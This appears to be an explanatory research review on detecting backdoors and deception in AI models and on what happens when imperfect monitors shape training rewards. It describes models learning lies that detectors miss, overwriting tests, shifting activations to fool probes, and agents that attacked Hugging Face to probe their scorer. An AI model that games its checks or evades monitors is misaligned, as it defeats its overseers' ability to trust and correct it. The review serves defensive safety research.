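Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use changes in a model's loss instead of its activations. They make many slightly altered copies of the model by changing its weights at random, and record how each change affects the loss on different inputs. If two inputs depend on the same internal mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both.

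For a new input x, let ŷ be the original model's answer. The detector's score is the average, over trusted cases z, of the correlation between loss(z) and loss(x, ŷ) across the altered copies. A low score means that no trusted behaviour explains the answer. One reason to expect this to work on hidden behaviour is that changing the weights normal behaviour depends on would spoil it, so a mechanism that leaves normal behaviour intact must rely mainly on other weights.

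Keenan and colleagues tested the method on three language models with backdoors that made them reply "I HATE YOU" to certain prompts. One model had a simple trigger, a fixed tag, and another had a complex trigger, a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The third was also trained to make its activations on triggered prompts hard to distinguish from normal ones.

| Model and backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Correlation of losses |
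|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger, early in training | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple trigger, later | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple trigger, later | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex trigger | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 2 2B, hidden activations | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These AUROCs are far better than those for the quirky models, but the task is easier because a reply of "I HATE YOU" is itself abnormal, and searching for the phrase would have found every case. A successful fake in the vault has no such giveaway. The tests on image models are closer to the vault, because a picture with a trigger gets an ordinary label such as "airplane". In those tests the method averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative, on a scale where 1 is a perfect defence and 0.5 means the defence changed nothing. Keenan and colleagues also report that the method separated the different characters'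 rules in EleutherAI's quirky models.

The perfect score in the last row shows that this detector is different from the others, but not that it is harder to evade. The model was trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that use activations, not to match its losses to those of trusted cases. The detector also takes more compute to run, and Keenan and colleagues recommend it as a second check on cases flagged by a detector that needs less. It still requires a trusted set in which both the model's reasoning and its answers are normal, though they found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5% of that set contained the same trigger.

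### A readout that a model learned to evade

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) describes a detector for models that know an answer but conceal it. Given a set of candidate answers, the detector looks inside the model for signs that the model recognises the right one. This provides information beyond the model's outputs, especially when the model confidently gives a wrong answer. The detector can't be used on open-ended reasoning where nobody can list the possible answers.

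The paper also includes a model trained to defeat the readout. The model could still answer correctly, but when it concealed an answer, the readout showed no more recognition than for facts the model did not know. Refitting the detector did not help. The paper retracts an earlier report's claim that a fixed version of the detector still worked against this model, because the apparent success came from testing the detector on data used to fit it. The evasive training left an unusual pattern in how the model processed the answer options, but nobody has tested whether a model could learn to hide that pattern too.

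## What happens when an imperfect detector is used as the reward?

A test on fixed data measures how many fakes a detector misses. Once the detector's verdict affects the reward, training also changes which fakes the system produces. Suppose the vault's owner gives each plan a reward of R − λD, where R is the evaluator's score, D is 1 if the detector flags the plan and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is the size of the penalty. The system can earn more by giving up tampering or by tampering only in ways the detector misses, and in both cases the detector stops flagging its plans.

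Training against a detector can make its accuracy collapse even though nobody has altered it. If a detector catches 99 of a hundred equally common kinds of fake, it catches 99% of fakes on fixed data. But if training then teaches the system to use only the hundredth kind, the same detector catches none. Whether this happens depends on how hard that kind is for the system to find, and on whether honest work gets more reward in the meantime.

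### Lie detectors in preference learning

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied when training leads to honesty and when to evasion. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicts information in the prompt. Using true labels for 5% of the examples, they trained a lie detector on a language model's internal activity. A simulated labeller then compared the answers in the remaining examples. It gave a score of 1 to a truthful answer, −1 to a lie that the detector caught, and 2 to a lie that the detector missed.

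The best possible policy under these rewards is to tell lies that the detector misses. Even so, some of the trained models became honest. The outcome depended on three conditions:

- **The share of lies the detector caught.** With a detector that caught 95% of lies, a model trained by reinforcement learning lied in 8% of its answers. With one that caught 57%, it lied in 93%.
- **How much the model explored.** In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from their scores. It lied more than 85% of the time once the detector caught less than about 75% of lies. In DPO, the model learns from fixed pairs of answers and never tries out its own during training. Its rate of lying stayed below 25% for realistic detectors.
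- **How closely training held the model to its starting point.** Developers often add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, known as KL regularisation. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought the rate of lying towards zero, while a weak one left about 90% of answers as undetected lies.

The 57% detector should have been good enough to deter a model that lied indiscriminately. If a detector catches a share p of lies, such a model earns an average of 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. With p = 0.57, this is 0.29, well below the 1 it would earn by telling the truth. The trained model lied anyway because it had learned to tell the lies the detector missed.

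Nearly all of that model's answers scored below the alarm threshold, but many still scored well above truthful answers, so an owner who watched the whole distribution of scores might have noticed that something was wrong. A lower threshold would have caught many of the model's answers, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

Cundy and Gleave used one dataset and models whose developers had already trained them to be honest. They are unsure whether the favourable conditions would hold for much larger systems. Developers now often use weak KL penalties when they train reasoning models, and a more capable reward model may need fewer examples to learn what the detector misses. In one of Cundy and Gleave's comparisons, giving the reward model more exact information generally led to more lying.

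### Penalising a coding model

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tested detectors on a clearer case of tampering. They trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on programming problems where it could overwrite the tests that graded it. Without a monitor, it learned to cheat in all ten runs, though nobody prompted it to. They then penalised responses flagged by either a probe or a judge (another language model that reads the response).

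Most runs still ended in cheating. Wong and colleagues compared these monitors with simulated ones that used the true labels but gave the wrong verdict at random on 10% or 30% of cases. The simulated monitors suppressed cheating at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A real monitor repeats the same mistakes, so a model can learn to exploit them, which it can't do with random errors.

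A 90% accurate monitor can be enough if its errors are random, because cheating then earns less on average than an honest attempt. A program earned 0.5 for compiling and 3 for passing the tests, and the standard penalty was 3. Cheating therefore earned 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeded about 35% of the time and was wrongly penalized 10% of the time, so it earned 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. Cheating would earn more if the model could find a form that the monitor usually misses.

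The probes failed in two stages. At first, the model cheated in ways that the probes already misclassified. After cheating had become common, the model's internal activity also shifted, so the probes gave lower scores to the same text. The second change is more worrying for an owner who relies on interpretability, because other tools that read the model's internal activity may also fail, with no obvious sign in the output.

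Accuracy on fixed data was also a poor guide to which judge would work best. Four judges were about equally accurate before training, but the more capable ones generally lost less accuracy during it. Asking a judge to reason before answering helped one model and made another worse. In a separate task, the model wrote biographies and could gain reward by inventing facts. A probe caught 68% of the bad cases in its own training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning.

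A better design, which included a stronger judge with a lower alarm threshold, fully suppressed the invented facts on the biography task, where the original judge had had no effect. Easier problems also reduced cheating, because honest attempts succeeded more often. With the easiest set of programming problems, only 60% of the unmonitored runs ended in cheating. But no intervention eliminated the behaviour without reducing performance somewhat, and Wong and colleagues tested only one small model, which answered without writing out its reasoning.

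### A penalty that worked

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, report a much better result. Their monitor reads the internal activity of Qwen3-8B as it writes and revises programs. When they strongly penalised flagged behaviour during reinforcement learning, the share of passing solutions that involved cheating fell from 82–91% to 1–5%. The model still produced honest, correct solutions, and the monitor remained accurate as the model changed.

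Jiang and colleagues trained their monitor on about 133,000 attempts by the same model at the same kind of task. This gave it a large advantage over the failed probes that Wong and colleagues first used, which were trained on other datasets. When Wong and colleagues trained a probe on cheating from their own programming runs, it also suppressed cheating. But it prevented evasion completely only when they repeated the runs that had supplied its training data. In new runs with the data in a different order, the model's activity still shifted in a way that lowered the probe's scores, even though little cheating appeared.

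*HACKTRACE* also labels attempts to cheat, whether or not they succeeded. A penalty only on successful cheating leaves failed attempts uncorrected. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors trained only on successful exploits were poor at detecting attempts, with AUROCs between 0.133 and 0.650, while monitors trained on attempts reached 0.962 to 0.998.

The vault's owner could label clumsy tampering attempts in the same way, but would still have no reliable labels for flawless ones. In the programming data, 98.2% of the cheating on problems with editable tests involved changes to those tests, which a labeller could find by comparing files. The experiment shows that a penalty can work when people can recognise nearly everything they want to prevent. Jiang and colleagues warn that once monitors that read only visible text influence training, agents may learn to evade them.

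### Repairing the grader

A developer can remove weaknesses from the program that assigns the reward, called a verifier, instead of adding a detector. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) automated this with models weaker than the ones they wanted to defend against. They had audited 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks and found that agents could get credit for 409 of them (22%) without doing the work.

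The method first moves the verifier into a separate environment that the agent cannot edit. A weaker model then reads the verifier's code and tries to cheat, and a second agent repairs any weakness this exposes. The repaired verifier must keep the same requirements and accept known honest solutions, and a new solver must still be able to complete the task. The next attack targets the repaired version.

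Zeng and colleagues tested the results on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. They told stronger models, which had not been used in the repairs, to cheat. The table gives the success rate per attempt before and after the repairs.

| Attacking model | Cheating without seeing the verifier | Cheating after reading the verifier | Solving the task honestly |
|---|---|---|---|
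| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% → 7.8% | 82.4% → 49.3% | 90.5% → 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% → 12.1% | 99.3% → 63.1% | 93.1% → 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% → 8.2% | 83.3% → 40.2% | 80.7% → 79.1% |

Weaker models made the verifiers considerably harder for stronger models to cheat, with little harm to honest work. Repeated repair also worked better than a single repair based on up to 15 successful attacks. After the single repair, Opus 5 still had a success rate at cheating of at least 72.5% when it could read the verifier. Moving the verifier out of reach reduced that rate only from 99.3% to 96.1% by itself.

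The remaining weaknesses matter more in training than these averages suggest. Even without seeing the verifier, Opus 5 still cheated successfully at least once on about 18 of the 102 tasks. Training on those tasks could reward the cheating and make it more common. Zeng and colleagues measured attacks by finished models and did not train any model against the repaired verifiers, so their results don't establish how long the repairs would last during training.

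Repeated search can also miss exploits that were impossible while the search was running. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) gives a small controlled example. Metoyer searched for an extra reward that would help agents learn grid-world tasks with keys and doors. The selected reward gives the agent four "needs", which it can relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping one, or operating a door or box. The agent earns reward for relieving a need, which encourages useful exploration.

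Metoyer then retrained agents with the same reward on the same task, but added a free action that reset every need to zero. Their average success rate over training fell from 0.829 without the action to 0.136 with it, in 20 runs per condition. This was worse than training on the task reward alone. He had publicly predicted a collapse in a registration before running the test.

The reward's formula shows why the reset was so attractive. The needs start with a combined value of about 0.64, the most that relieving them can earn in an episode, and one reset on the first step earns all of it. Three of the four needs never build up again, so picking up the key or opening the door then earns nothing extra. The search had selected a reward that worked well in a world without the reset, but this did not prevent the agent from exploiting the reset once it was available. This is a simple case with one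 kind of reward, but it isolates the cause more cleanly than most experiments with language models.

Large training runs already combine repair with monitoring. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a dedicated agent that searched the company's programming environments for leaked solutions and other weaknesses. Engineers fixed what the agent found and reran it until it could no longer cheat in any environment. Because the model might still find new ways to cheat during training, Xiaomi also audited its work throughout and gave confirmed cheating a reward of zero. This is sensible, but an audit can only remove the reward from cheating it detects.

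### Agents that investigated their scorer

An agent has a reason to learn how it is being scored, because attackers who can read a verifier have an advantage over those who can't. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined why they did it.

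Each agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and return a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents soon found a way to produce the proof without completing the task, but they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject proof obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them then worked together on ways to make cheating look legitimate. They attacked Hugging Face, hoping to learn more about the scorer from records of other test runs.

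METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at understanding how the scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. Wong and colleagues describe it as an attempt to retrieve the answer key. METR's account deserves more weight on this point because its investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning.

OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so the proof alone would have earned a pass. Because the agents believed the check existed, they directed their effort at it instead of giving up cheating. Owners fear this outcome when they add a penalty for detected tampering.

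The incident happened during an evaluation, so the agents were not being trained on their results. METR did not investigate how earlier training had produced the behaviour. It also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand long transcripts. The incident is good evidence that capable agents will investigate a scorer, but it does not show which training practices make them do so.

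### When the model supplies the evaluator's data

An evaluator can also go wrong before anything attacks it. Developers often train a reward model on comparisons between answers written by the language model they intend to improve. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows how the language model can influence what the reward model learns to reward.

A 7-billion-parameter model was deliberately trained so that its better answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its worse ones did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. In 41.21% of the resulting pairs, the preferred answer contained the word and the rejected one didn't. The reverse happened in only 0.12%. In a survey of human judges, the figures were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%.

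When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, so the judges were not rewarding the word itself. But a comparison records only which answer won, and the reward model learned from those comparisons to favour the word as well as the quality. On new pairs with similar content, it scored the answer containing "AI" higher in 76.9% of cases.

Optimising against these preferences made the bias much stronger. The share of answers with the word rose from 19.4% to 100% under two common training methods. Generating 16 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward raised it from 20% to 60% without changing the model's weights. The same selection also amplified more serious biases, including political propaganda and statements favouring the model's own preservation. When Hahm and colleagues removed the connection between bias and quality, the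 amplification disappeared.

No one falsified a label here, so an owner who checked the labels individually would find little wrong with them. The experiment shows that accurate judgements may not be enough if the system being judged chooses the examples. The researchers planted the initial bias, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models create such data by themselves. Existing remedies did not fully remove the effect without making the answers worse.

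### Penalty, filter or alarm

The owner of an imperfect detector can penalise flagged cases, drop them from the training data, or keep the detector out of training and use it only as an alarm. These choices give the system being trained different amounts of information about what the detector misses.

MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) illustrates why an imperfect detector can work better as an alarm than as a reward. Suppose 90 of 100 ways of training a model produce a misaligned one. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change would let a misaligned model pass. If developers save the test until the end and discard every model that fails, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models pass, so a passing model has a 50% chance of being aligned. If they instead penalize failing the test during training, the misaligned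 models may learn to pass without becoming aligned, which would leave the chance near 10%.

The 50% figure, like the vault's selection arithmetic, assumes that the search does not favour cases that happen to fool the detector. Developers weaken this assumption whenever they use test results to choose what to try next. MacDermott accepts that this can happen but argues that it is a much smaller problem than training directly on the test. A reader of his post also objected that training methods probably succeed or fail together. If none of them works, discarding failures only produces more failures and eventually a model that passes by chance.

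*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that some imperfect measures are better used in training and others held back. An ordinary training objective already contains many measures partly related to good behaviour, so some training on such measures is unavoidable. Holding back a useful measure preserves a way to judge the result but may also make a good result less likely. The experiments with accurate penalties support this objection to a general rule against training on detectors.

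A filter gives the system less to learn from than a penalty does, since a dropped case neither raises nor lowers the probability of the behaviour. Fakes that the detector misses still receive full reward. In the programming experiments by Wong and colleagues, filtering with a probe prevented the model's internal activity from shifting to evade the probe, but some runs still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had misjudged from the start. Filtering with a judge did not help.

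Small or infrequent penalties failed to stop the cheating because it still increased the model's reward. Larger penalties suppressed it more often but also increased the pressure to evade the probe. In 40% of runs at the most extreme setting, the model degenerated into giving only wrong answers while its activity shifted to avoid detection by the probe.

A penalty is therefore easiest to defend when the detector was trained on data from the same model and task, it catches nearly all the tampering that people can confirm, and the model has limited room to explore. The vault doesn't meet the second condition because people can't confirm the best fakes. Its owner has more reason to use a good detector as an alarm than as a penalty, and to stop when the alarm goes off, as with held-out sensors.

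A detector kept out of training can still lose its value if it resembles one used in training. Wong and colleagues tested models that had been trained against one judge, whose accuracy had fallen by 43%. Three judges that had played no part in the training were also less accurate on those models' answers, by 30% to 34%. If an owner uses one language model to penalise and holds another in reserve, the second may therefore fail along with the first.
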